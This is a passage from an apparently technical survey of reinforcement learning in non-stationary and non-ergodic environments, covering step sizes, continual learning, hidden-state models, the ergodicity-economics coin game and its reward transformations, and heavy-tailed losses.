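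To find the best policy, one replaces the average over actions with a maximum. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if transitions, rewards and discounting are fixed, the optimal values are the same at every step. They also prove that the rule an optimal policy uses at any single step is still optimal when applied at every step. A programmer can therefore look for one table of values and one rule.

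Without a fixed environment, a Q-learning table needs a separate set of values for each step, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Chen and Allen test this on a grid of 24 cells, where a robot can move in four directions and winds in three columns blow it backwards on a six-step cycle. An ordinary table, with one value per cell and direction, has 24 × 4 = 96 entries, while one with separate values for each of the 200 steps in a run has 19,200. The larger table is necessary because the wind in the seventh column drops for only one step in six, so a robot in the sixth column should step forward at one point in the cycle and wait at the others. Ordinary Q-learning failed to learn the best route, but the time-indexed version found it.

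Time-indexed values also require more knowledge. Calculating them means working backwards from the last step, which requires knowing p_t for every step in between. A robot that learns them by trial and error has to repeat the same 200 steps many times, with the winds on the same schedule, because each combination of cell and time comes up at most once per run. This works if the changes repeat in every run, but if a change happens only once, the robot visits each entry in the table at most once.

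### Step sizes and old experience

Q-learning estimates the optimal values without knowing p. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each time the agent takes a in s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves towards the newest evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) lists fixed transitions and rewards among the assumptions under which such algorithms converge to the optimal values. Chen and Allen give two further conditions for Q-learning. The agent must try every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, and the step sizes for each pair must sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number.

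A step size of 1/n at the nth visit satisfies the condition on step sizes. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the estimate can recover from any starting point. The sum of the squares converges to about 1.64, so the effect of random noise dies away. But as the steps shrink, the estimate responds more and more slowly to changes in the quantity it estimates.

Suppose a slot machine has one arm that pays 1 for the first 1,000 pulls and 0 after that, and another that always pays 0.5. A step size of 1/n makes the estimate of the first arm's value a running average. After 1,000 pulls it is 1, and after m more pulls it is 1,000/(1,000 + m), so it takes another 1,000 pulls to fall to 0.5. A learner that always chooses the arm with the higher estimate loses 0.5 on each of these pulls, or 500 in total. With a constant step size of 0.1, each payment of 0 multiplies the estimate by 0.9.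 It falls below 0.5 after seven pulls (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), and the learner loses 3.5.

A constant step size violates the condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum, so the estimate never settles if rewards are noisy. At α = 0.1, it is about as noisy as an average over 19 pulls. If the arm's reward is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with 0.015 for a running average over 1,000 pulls. A learner that kept pulling this arm would rate it below an alternative valued at 0.5 roughly a fifth of the time. The best step size depends on how noisy the rewards are and how often their distribution changes. So do the best settings for other remedies, such as averaging over a recent window or restarting the average.

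An agent also gives up more reward to meet the requirement to keep trying every action when the environment changes. Once both learners have moved to the 0.5 arm, neither would detect it if the first arm's reward returned to 1. A common solution is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε. In a fixed environment the agent can explore less as its estimates improve, but in a changing one it has to keep exploring.

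In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) compared Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 to Q-learning with a step size that shrank to zero. The environment consisted of ten grid worlds with different walls and rewards. At each step there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a switch to another grid world, and the agent couldn't see which one was active. Over 250 runs, Q-learning with the constant step size earned more reward. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising, since they had designed the environment so that no fixed policy could stay optimal.

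Many systems also train on stored experience. DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network, saves each transition (the state, action, reward and next state) in a buffer and trains on random samples from it. This makes good use of data in a fixed environment, because an old transition is as valid a sample of p(s′|s, a) as a new one, even if the agent's policy has improved since. After the environment changes, the buffer still holds transitions from the old one. If a buffer holds the last 1,000 pulls of the slot machine's first arm, its average takes 500 pulls after the change to fall to 0.5. A constant step size doesn't solve this, because most of the rewards the learner samples are still old.

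### Resets and average returns

Training usually takes place in episodes. Each episode starts from a standard state, and when it ends, the program resets the environment. Resets let the agent revisit a situation and try something else. They also make the returns of a fixed policy independent draws from one distribution, so the average return over many episodes estimates J(π) just as a random held-out test estimates R(h).

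Bowling and Elelimy point out that nobody can reset the real world to estimate an expected return by repetition. The average reward over one long run is an alternative, but if the agent can't get back from some places, a high average may only show that it ended up somewhere good. In their example, an agent's first action is either LEFT, which leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock, or RIGHT, which leads to endless games of Go against a strong player. The agent knows nothing about either option in advance, yet one that happens to go left will outscore one that goes right and learns to win most of its games. Neither game's rules change, so the problem is a lack of ergodicity.

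In one test of learning without resets, PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, was trained for 50 million steps on a version of Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, that never restarts. In all ten runs the agent learned for a time and then failed, always within the first 20 million steps. The simulator's physics stayed the same, so a change in the physics can't explain the failures. Network size can't explain them either, because earlier saved versions of the same network would almost always have earned more reward from the points where the agent was failing. This is evidence from a single task that the usual recipe, with settings commonly used on the standard benchmark, does not carry over to a world without resets, though other settings might have worked.

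Developers also rely on repeated runs when they choose settings such as the step size. *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common procedure for Atari video games, in which researchers test each setting for 200 million frames, pick the best, and report its results over 200 million frames. For a system that has to learn throughout its deployment, this is equivalent to running every setting through the whole deployment and then starting again with the best one. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the settings using an early part of the system's lifetime and then keep them fixed.

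### Other learning agents

An environment can look non-stationary to an agent even if its rules are fixed, because other agents in it are learning. Padakandla notes that the dynamics each agent observes depend on what all the agents do. With two agents, the transition probabilities that the first one observes are

p₁(s′|s, a₁) = Σ_a₂ π₂(a₂|s) × p(s′|s, a₁, a₂)

Here p is fixed, but p₁ changes whenever the second agent changes its policy π₂.

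Suppose two delivery firms each choose between a north road and a south road. A trip on either road takes 10 minutes if only one firm uses it and 20 minutes if both do. If each firm takes the north road 90% of the time, each finds that trips north average 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 minutes and trips south average 11, so both learn to go south. If both then go south 90% of the time, the averages are reversed and what each firm learned is wrong. The roads haven't changed, but each firm's data is out of date because the other firm responded to the same evidence.

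### The case against a fixed solution

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that researchers should no longer treat learning as a search for a fixed solution that ends once the solution is found. It also argues against two other habits of thought. One is modelling environments in much more detail than agents; the field has a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. The other is assuming that any goal amounts to maximising a reward.

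Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would give up the first two habits but only qualify the assumption about reward. A reward function can represent preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires ranking every pair of outcomes, even pairs such as justice and happiness that some philosophers consider incomparable.

Every MDP has an optimal policy that never needs to change, so a researcher who models a problem as an MDP has already assumed that learning can end once that policy is found. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want researchers to study learning as continual adaptation too. They leave open how to evaluate an agent when there is no optimum to compare it with, and whether standard tools such as regret still apply.

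Bowling and Elelimy extend this argument. The latest version of their paper, which adds David Szepesvari and Martha White as authors, criticises four foundations of the field and proposes a replacement for each.

| Foundation | Objection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The MDP is the right model | It usually comes with the assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other | A history process, where the next observation may depend on everything so far |
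| The goal is an optimal policy or another fixed product | A fixed optimum would end learning, and a limited agent may be unable to store it | Good behaviour throughout: all past experience is training and all future experience is testing |
| Expected return measures success | Estimating it requires restarts | Regret about alternatives in the situations the agent actually met (hindsight rationality) |
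| Benchmarks consist of episodes | They favour methods that rely on resets | Environments without resets or an obvious state |

They argue that the four foundations support one another, which makes them hard to replace one at a time. A researcher who wants an optimal policy needs a model in which one exists and a benchmark on which an agent can find it. They acknowledge that the foundations contributed to many of the field's successes, including AlphaGo, and that the MDP works well for Go, where players can repeat any position by replaying the moves. They also consider continual learning unnecessary for Go.

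Their case against the MDP relies heavily on the claim that a real agent never returns to an earlier state. This is literally true in almost any rich environment, whether or not its rules change. But a learner seldom needs exactly the same state again, only one that is similar in the ways that affect the reward, and a delivery robot meets plenty of similar street corners. The objection is much stronger for actions that an agent cannot undo. Their proposal also keeps more of the old framework than the table suggests. The agent still aims to maximise an expected discounted sum of rewards, and they concede that expected return may still be necessary for leaderboards.

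### When the best agent never stops learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues define endless adaptation precisely. The designer chooses a set of fixed policies, called a basis. For a neural network, the basis might contain one policy for every possible setting of its weights. Learning means switching between members of the basis in response to experience. An agent stops learning if, after some possible history, it behaves like a single member of the basis forever. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

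Whether a problem qualifies depends on the basis as well as the environment. In De Silva and colleagues' alternating process, 1 has probability 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. Suppose an agent earns a point for each correct guess. If the basis contains only the policies "always guess 0" and "always guess 1", the best agent switches between them at every step and never stops learning. If the designer adds the policy "guess 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps", the best agent can adopt it and stop learning.

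Abel, Precup and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and prove that, apart from trivial cases, every continual problem is not continual under some other basis. They reply that any definition of learning needs some reference point, and that in practice memory and computing power limit the choice of basis. This defends the definition well as a way to describe a particular system. It also means that the definition concerns the fit between an agent and its environment, so calling a problem "continual" doesn't establish that the environment is changing. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent will ever stop, so the definition doesn't come with a test.

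Bowling and Elelimy describe the big world hypothesis, which they take from a 2024 paper by Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, as the idea that the world is far more complex than anything an agent can represent. Such a world would look unpredictably non-stationary to the agent even if it were stationary, which is a reason to expect the assumption of a fixed environment to fit poorly.

Suppose a robot walks around a building where 1,000 steps of carpet alternate with 1,000 steps of tile. Its sensor reads 1 on carpet and 0 on tile, and its entire memory is one number, which it uses to predict the next reading. If the number settles at the long-run average of 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 at every step. If the number moves a tenth of the way towards each new reading, the robot makes large errors only shortly after the floor changes, and the average squared error is about 0.005. The robot does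 much better if it keeps learning, even though the building never changes. If it had enough memory for a map, it could learn the layout once and then stop learning.

Kumar et al. (2025), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also conclude, in general terms, that limits on the information an agent can use may make it worthwhile for the agent to keep adapting indefinitely, even in a stationary environment. They add that regret per step, which usually vanishes as an agent accumulates information, typically persists for agents with these limits.

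Standard benchmarks are poorly suited to testing the hypothesis. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forager* that the Atari benchmark requires only 128 bytes of working memory and 4 kilobytes of program storage, while the original DQN agent has over 1.7 million adjustable parameters, which makes the agent much bigger than its world. Outside such games, how far the hypothesis applies depends on the task as well as the size of the world, because an agent in a huge building may need to know only a few things about the building.

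### The reply from hidden state

Defenders of the MDP can answer that a changing environment is a fixed environment with a part the agent cannot see. In the environment with ten grid worlds, let k be the index of the active grid world, and treat the pair (s, k) as the state. At each step, k stays the same with probability 0.999 and otherwise changes according to a fixed rule. The environment is therefore a stationary MDP, with a Bellman equation and an optimal policy. Since the agent sees s but not k, its problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The same approach works for a rival whose policy changes, if the state includes that policy, and for changes on a fixed schedule, if the state includes the time.

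This reply is correct and can lead to better learners. An agent that can't see k can still calculate the probability of each value of k from everything it has observed, and use those probabilities as its state. On the slot machine, a learner that knew the first arm pays only 1s or only 0s for long stretches would switch after a single 0, while a learner with a constant step size of 0.1 needs seven.

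An agent may be unable to learn an environment's dynamics even if they have a fixed description. An arm that always gives a reward of 1 and an arm that gives 1 for 1,000 pulls and then 0 are both stationary MDPs if the state includes a hidden counter of pulls. They produce identical data for the first 1,000 pulls, so no learner can tell them apart until the second arm's reward drops to 0. Adding the time to the state also means that no state occurs twice in a single run, but Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires infinitely many visits to each state-action pair. Hidden state is most useful when it takes a few values that keep recurring, because the agent can then learn how to act in each.

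Even with enough data, the search may be too large. If the agent cannot see the full state, the best action may depend on the whole history, and Padakandla calls the set of history-dependent policies a "large intractable space". With only two actions and two possible observations, there are 4¹⁰ (over a million) ten-step histories, and a policy has to specify what to do after each one. Modelling hidden state also does not let the agent undo its actions. Bowling and Elelimy say in the first version of their paper that moving to POMDPs would not answer all their concerns, because they object mainly to the assumptions that come with these models.

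Tang and colleagues tested how much an agent can gain from inferring hidden state. Their agents collected mushrooms in a grid world but could see only a small area of it. The rewards followed a hidden schedule, so that an agent did best by collecting purple mushrooms in one region at first and yellow ones in another after a switch. Over 10 million steps, DQN and PPO did much worse than a search program that could see the whole map and all the rewards. Both improved when the researchers gave them a fading record of recent rewards. A version of PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, performed almost as well as the search program.

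If the recurrent network had fully learned the hidden schedule, it could have stopped learning without performing worse. When the researchers froze its weights after 5 million steps, its performance dropped sharply. The frozen agents with memory still did better than those without it. Memory had therefore let the agents infer part of the hidden state, and they were making up for the rest by relearning after each switch.

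In a harder version, a mushroom species goes extinct once the agent has eaten 10,000 of its mushrooms, and a new species with a new colour and new rewards replaces it. A fixed rule generates the new species, so this environment is also stationary if described completely enough. Within 10 million steps, none of the learning agents did better than a simple program that searches only the area it can see. That program had the advantage of knowing every mushroom's current reward, which the agents had to learn by eating the mushrooms.

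## When an average misdescribes a single agent

Even if an environment's rules never change and an agent knows all of them, the expected return can be a poor predictor of what that agent will receive. For example, the tosses of the coin drawn blindly from a bag are stationary but not ergodic, so the average over many players does not describe what any one player will see.

### When the two averages agree

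Once an agent follows a fixed policy, a Markov decision process (MDP) becomes a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, with a reward for each transition. Baumann and colleagues prove that the rewards are ergodic if the chain can reach any state from any other, does not move through its states in a fixed cycle, and has a starting state drawn from the stationary distribution, the probabilities over states that stay the same from one step to the next.

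A second theorem drops the condition on the starting state and guarantees asymptotic ergodicity, meaning that the two averages agree once the process has settled down. This theorem allows the chain to leave some states for good, as long as it can end up in only one group of states. Both theorems assume a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities.

Suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 on every day it works. A working machine breaks down overnight with probability 0.1, and a technician repairs a broken one overnight with probability 0.4. In the long run, every machine works on 80% of days. If all the machines start out working, their expected reward is 1 on the first day, 0.9 on the second and 0.85 on the third, and it approaches 0.8. These rewards are asymptotically ergodic. If each machine instead starts out working with probability 0.8, the expected reward is 0.8 every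 day, and the rewards are ergodic in the strict sense.

The machines that all start in working order are the opposite case from the coins in the bag. Their payments are not stationary, because the probability of a payment falls over the first few days, but every machine has the same long-run average.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if every reward is 1, the rewards are ergodic whatever the chain does. Ergodicity can fail if the chain can end up in either of two separate groups of states, as with the two coins in the bag. It can also fail if each reward depends on the rewards before it.

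The definition concerns the average reward, not the total. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) confuses the two in an example where the reward at each step is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It calls these rewards non-ergodic because the variance of the total grows without limit. But after 10,000 steps the total is typically about 100 away from zero, so the average is about 0.01 away, and it gets closer as the run continues. The first of the two theorems covers this environment, so its rewards are ergodic.

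### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues introduce the problem with a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The robot can take a direct route of 10 steps or a safe route of 20. The direct route is crowded, and on average a passer-by permanently wrecks the robot on one trip in 100. The direct route has an expected reward of 0.99 × 90 ≈ 89 points per trip, compared with 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be wrecked eventually, while one that always takes the safe route can keep earning forever.

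This is a good argument against judging a route by a single trip, but not against expected return. The probability that the robot survives its first k direct trips is 0.99ᵏ, so its expected total over n trips is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

This total never exceeds 8,910 points, which is 90 points for each of an expected 99 successful trips. The safe route's total, 80n, has no upper limit and is already higher at 23 trips (1,840 points to 1,839). Over a fixed time instead, the direct robot can make twice as many trips, and the safe route takes about 1,900 steps to overtake it. In either case, an agent that maximises expected return over a long enough horizon will choose the safe route.

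Only steep discounting changes this conclusion. If the agent multiplies the value of each successive trip by another factor of γ, always taking the direct route is worth 89.1/(1 − 0.99γ) and always taking the safe route is worth 80/(1 − γ). The safe route is worth more whenever γ is above about 0.92.

The direct route's rewards are asymptotically ergodic. Every robot that keeps taking it ends up destroyed, so the expected reward on a late trip and the average reward along a single run both approach zero. The direct route is a problem because the first trip is unrepresentative of later ones.

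### The coin game

A longer horizon does not help in the coin game. Baumann and colleagues take this game from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory. A player starts with 100 and bets a fraction F of their current wealth on each toss of a fair coin. The player gains 50% of the bet on heads and loses 40% of it on tails.

If an agent stakes everything (F = 1), each toss multiplies its wealth by 1.5 on heads or 0.6 on tails. The expected multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But in a long run about half the tosses are tails, and a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical multiplier per round is therefore √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

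For other stakes, one head and one tail multiply wealth by

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²

This is highest at F = 0.25, where it equals 1.0125, or growth of about 0.6% per round. At F = 0.5 it is exactly 1, so a player who regularly stakes more than half loses in the long run. The table compares four constant stakes.

| Fraction staked | Expected growth per round | Long-run growth per round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
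|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 0.6% | 346 | 186 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0% | 1,181 | 100 |
| 1 | 5% | −5.1% | 13,150 | 0.52 |

The median and the expected value differ so much because a few lucky runs account for most of the expected wealth. When the player stakes everything, more than half of the expected wealth after 100 rounds comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which happen about 16 times in a million. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%. After 1,000 rounds, the chance of being ahead is about 1 in 7,000.

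Expected wealth after T rounds is 100 × (1 + 0.05F)ᵀ, so staking everything maximises it at every horizon, although ruin becomes more likely under that strategy as the horizon grows. The coin game is therefore a stronger case against maximising expected return than the delivery robot.

The distribution of wealth spreads out from round to round, so a description that uses wealth as the state is not stationary. But the coin never changes and its tosses are i.i.d., so a learner has no reason to discard old tosses. It would have a reason if the coin's bias drifted.

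### What a standard algorithm learned

A learning algorithm estimates expected return from a limited number of runs, so it might not find the stake that maximises that return. Baumann and colleagues (2023) tested this with PPO at its default settings. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. The median player ended with 0.00025 of the original 100.

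This is terrible, but staking everything would be worse, leaving a median of about 10⁻²¹. A constant stake of about 69% would produce a median close to the observed one. PPO had therefore learned to stake too much for long-run growth but less than the amount that maximises expected wealth.

The policy averaged 115 over the 100 runs. Its average rose to about 48,010 over a million runs, because the larger sample included some of the rare runs with enormous winnings.

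### Why averaging over time is not enough

A natural response is to maximise the average reward over a long run. Average-reward reinforcement learning does roughly this, by choosing the policy with the highest value of

limit as T → ∞ of E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] / T

This objective solves the delivery robot's problem. The direct route has an average reward of zero because every robot that takes it is eventually destroyed, while the safe route averages 80 per trip.

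The average-reward objective does not solve the coin game, because it takes the expectation before the limit. For a player who stakes everything, the expected gain per round over T rounds is 100 × (1.05ᵀ − 1)/T, which is higher than for any smaller stake and grows without bound as T increases. In a single run, the player eventually loses almost all of the original 100 and cannot lose more than that, so the gain per round approaches zero. The order of the two operations would not matter if the rewards were ergodic.

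Dropping the expectation would rule out staking everything but would not single out the quarter stake. Wealth almost surely grows exponentially with any constant stake between zero and a half, so the gain per round goes to infinity for every such stake. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) describe this problem for growing wealth in general and solve it by comparing the growth of a transformed version of wealth.

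### Learning a transformation of the reward

The logarithm is the right transformation for the coin game. When the player stakes a quarter of their wealth, heads adds 0.118 to the logarithm of wealth and tails subtracts 0.105, whether the player has 1 or 1,000,000. The increments are i.i.d., so their expected value, 0.006, is also their long-run average along almost every run. An ordinary algorithm that maximises the expected sum of these increments therefore also maximises long-run growth.

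In a 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues trained PPO on changes in the logarithm of wealth. After 1,000 rounds, the players' median wealth was 5,645 and their average wealth was 15,883. Staking a quarter of wealth every round would give a median of about 50,000, so PPO improved greatly but did not find the best policy. In some training runs, it got stuck at staking nothing.

Choosing the logarithm requires knowing how the rewards work, and the paper's main contribution is an algorithm that learns a transformation from data. The algorithm collects a run of returns and estimates how the typical size of the next change depends on the current return. It then rescales the returns so that the changes are about the same size whatever the current return. In the coin game, the typical change is proportional to current wealth x, so the rescaling needed is the integral of 1/x, which is the logarithm.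 With a learned transformation, the median player finished with 17,517.

The results depend on the choice of transformation. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, an older approach that also transforms returns, often uses an exponential function. In the coin game, the risk-averse version learned to stake nothing, and the risk-seeking version produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

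The researchers also tested their method on two standard control tasks, using a simpler learning algorithm called REINFORCE. In cart-pole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The transformation improved performance slightly when they doubled the pole's length after training and tested the agent over longer episodes. In reacher, an agent moves a jointed arm to a target. When they lengthened one part of the arm after training, only the agent with the transformation still performed well.

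These results are weaker evidence about ergodicity than those from the coin game, because each test changed the environment between training and use, which is a distribution shift. The researchers justify the tests by citing a known connection between robustness to heavy-tailed outcomes and robustness to errors in a model of the environment. But they also mention another reason the transformation may help: it makes returns grow more evenly, which could make them easier for an algorithm to optimise.

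The method needs a complete run of returns before it can compute a transformation, so it does not suit algorithms that update after every step. The transformation depends only on the accumulated return, but in a more complicated environment the right one might also depend on the agent's state and actions.

### Adding a growth term to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the expected return in the objective and add a second term for growth:

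(1 − λ) × expected return + λ × G

G is the long-run growth rate along a single run, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. If G is known, the corresponding version of Q-learning's update rule provably converges. The theory assumes that the chain can reach every state from every other and that some transformation would make the rewards ergodic, although the algorithm doesn't need to find that transformation.

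In practice G is unknown. When rewards multiply from step to step, one can calculate it from the geometric mean of the multipliers, as √(1.5 × 0.6) gives the growth factor in the coin game. But a geometric mean does not work with negative values, and the ratio of two negative totals can make a decline look like growth. Sheng and Baumann instead add up the rewards in a window of N steps, take the Nth root of the sum's absolute value, and restore the sum's sign.

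The modified formula's result depends on starting wealth as well as the growth rate. Suppose wealth grows by 50% in each of two rounds. Starting from 100, the gains are 50 and 75, and the formula gives √125 ≈ 11. Starting from 1,000, it gives √1,250 ≈ 35, although the growth rate is the same. The formula also compresses large rewards, which may explain some of its benefits.

Baumann and colleagues report that an agent trained on this term alone (λ = 1) learned a winning strategy in the coin game. Sheng and Baumann tested mixtures of the two terms on cart-pole and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Their method had a higher median score than multi-step Q-learning for every non-zero λ they tried in Lunar Lander and for most values in cart-pole.

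In Lunar Lander, however, their method used separate windows while the baseline used overlapping ones, so the added term may not account for the whole difference. They also describe cart-pole's rewards as relatively ergodic, which makes it hard to attribute an improvement there to a remedy for non-ergodicity. The method works only with a limited set of distinct actions and requires tuning both λ and N.

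### Training on repeated choices

The third remedy that Baumann and colleagues review keeps the rewards unchanged but has the agent face the same choice many times in each training episode. The agent chooses between a safe action, which multiplies its wealth by a known amount, and a risky one, which multiplies it by a larger or smaller amount. The researchers vary p, the probability that the risky action turns out badly, and record the value at which the agent starts to prefer the safe action.

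Suppose the coin game multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, the safe action leaves wealth unchanged, and p is the probability of the 0.6 multiplier. As p rises, an agent that maximises long-run growth should switch from the gamble to the safe action at about 0.44, and one that maximises expected wealth should switch at about 0.56. A fair coin falls between these thresholds, so the two objectives favour different actions. In the experiments, agents trained on single choices switched at the expected-wealth threshold, while agents trained on repeated choices switched at around the growth threshold. Repetition also improved performance in the coin game itself.

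Repetition alone cannot explain this result. For independent rounds, the expected final multiplier is the product of each round's expected multiplier, so an agent that calculated expectations exactly would switch at p ≈ 0.56 however many rounds it played. The likely explanation is that extremely lucky runs become so rare in long episodes that training seldom includes them, so the agent's estimates move toward the outcome of a typical run. If so, the method relies on a sampling error, and much more training could in principle restore the preference for risk. The method also requires the agent to learn how its state changes over a whole episode, which is hard in complex environments.

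Researchers have tried all three remedies only in simple environments. Baumann and colleagues add that nobody has yet developed a principled measure of how non-ergodic a benchmark is. Without one, it is hard to know how often standard reinforcement learning has this problem outside examples like the coin game.

### The dispute over expected utility

Many economists reply that none of this is an argument against maximising an expectation. Expected utility theory, which dates from the eighteenth century, assumes that people maximise the expected value of a function of their wealth, called utility. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a person with 100 should refuse to stake it all. Collins, in *Ergodicity economics a primer*, calculates an expected utility of 0.5 × ln(150) + 0.5 × ln(60) = 4.55 for the bet, compared with ln(100) = 4.61 for refusing it. Maximising expected logarithmic utility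 also leads to staking a quarter of one's wealth. The transformation that fixed PPO is mathematically a utility function.

*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) argues that expected utility theory doesn't assume ergodicity. The theory applies to a single decision by one person, whether or not anyone ever receives the average. The paper also gives an example in which maximising growth leads to an absurd choice. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving a tiny fraction of a cent. In each round, process B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of multiplying wealth by 10 to the power of −200,000 and otherwise multiplies it by 10, so the person ends up with $10 million with a probability above 99.9%. Process A has the higher average growth rate because the rare disaster in B is so extreme,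 but almost anyone would choose B.

The example depends on a short horizon. Over hundreds of thousands of rounds, the disaster in B would almost certainly happen, and A would leave the person with more. With only three rounds, the long-run growth rate is as irrelevant as the expected reward from a single trip was for the delivery robot. The example still counts against treating growth as a general rule for decisions, since people often face a risk only a few times.

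Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on the problem of dividing savings between a risky fund and a safe account. If μ − r is the fund's expected return above the safe rate and σ is its volatility, the share of savings that maximises long-run growth is

(μ − r) / σ²

For a standard family of utility functions, expected utility theory recommends investing a fraction (μ − r) / (aσ²) of savings in the fund, where a measures the investor's risk aversion. This equals the growth-maximising fraction when a = 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. If the excess return (μ − r) is 4% and the volatility (σ) is 20%, growth maximisation recommends that every investor put all their savings in the fund, while expected utility theory recommends 25% for an investor with a = 4.

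Toda objects that ergodicity economics has produced few testable predictions. He doubts that it can handle even a simple problem in which someone earns, spends and invests over three periods. But he accepts that the portfolio formula is testable, which is hard to reconcile with the charge in his title.

Proponents of ergodicity economics reply that expected utility theory can fit almost any choice because it does not say which utility function to use. London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* presents the programme as one possible explanation of where nonlinear utility functions come from. In Peters and Adamou's account, they come from the way wealth changes. The function is linear when gains and losses add to wealth, as for someone with a wage and no savings, and logarithmic when they multiply it, as for an investor. Peters and Adamou extend this match to a wider class of processes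 and make the testable prediction that people should act as if their utility function had changed when the rules for gains and losses change.

Meder and colleagues tested this by asking people to make 312 choices between gambles that added or subtracted money, and 312 between gambles that multiplied it. People were more cautious with the multiplying gambles, as the theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues suggest that people may instead find multiplication harder to judge and avoid gambles they don't understand. They also object that the researchers analysed each choice as if it paid out separately, although participants were paid only a final sum based on ten randomly selected rounds.

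*Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023) answers a related critique by Matthew Ford and John Kay and cites laboratory experiments in which the two theories make different predictions. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay maintain that their criticism remains unanswered.

The outcome of this dispute matters much less for reinforcement learning, because the dispute is mainly about why people choose as they do, while a developer decides what an agent maximises. Both sides would reject expected wealth as the objective for a lone player of the coin game, and both could accept the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. The economists are right that this is still an expectation, so the game is better evidence against using wealth as the reward than against maximising an expectation.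 Ergodicity economics adds a way to choose the reward from the dynamics when the aim is long-run growth.

That aim depends on who bears the results. If 1,000 players with separate coins pooled their wealth and shared it equally after every round, each would grow richer by almost 5% per round while staking everything. For a company that can pool its agents' results this way, expected wealth is close to what it will receive.

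### Heavy-tailed losses

An average can also mislead when a process is both stationary and ergodic. The average along every run then approaches the true mean, but may do so too slowly to be useful. This happens with heavy-tailed losses, where rare, extreme events account for much of the mean.

Suppose model A has a loss of 100,000 in one case out of 10,000 and a loss of 1 otherwise, so its expected loss is about 11. Model B always has a loss of 2. In a test on 1,000 independent cases, there is a 90% chance that the rare loss never occurs. A's average loss is then 1, and it looks better than B. If the rare loss occurs once, A's average is about 101, roughly nine times its expected loss, so no test of this size can give an average close to 11.

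A test on a million cases would include about 100 of the rare events and give a reasonable estimate. In a heavy-tailed distribution, by contrast, disasters have no typical size, and larger samples keep turning up larger losses. The usual example is the "80/20" Pareto distribution, in which a fifth of cases account for four-fifths of the total. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) states that about 92% of observations from such a distribution fall below the true mean. According to *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), averaging 10¹⁴ observations from it is as reliable as averaging 30 from a normal distribution.

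The number of observations needed falls quickly as the tail gets thinner. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) calculates that 543 are enough for a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 3, whereas the 80/20 case has an exponent of about 1.14. The developer therefore needs to know how heavy the tail is before deciding whether a test set is large enough, but the evidence about the tail consists of the same rare events that make the mean hard to estimate. The bound that justifies empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does not help, because it assumes that losses stay between 0 and 1. Worst-case objectives do not rely on the mean, but they too require an assumption about how bad the rare events can be.

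The coin game combines this problem with non-ergodicity. If PPO's policy was equivalent to staking a constant 69% of wealth each round, expected wealth after 1,000 rounds was about 4 × 10¹⁶, far above the average of 48,010 over a million runs.

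## What can be proved about learning during change

A learner that keeps updating while its environment changes has to decide how much old data to use. Old data helps average out noise but may describe conditions that no longer hold. Theorists have worked out how well the best compromise can perform, which algorithms come close to it, and how much it helps to know in advance how much the environment will change.

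### How much of the past to use

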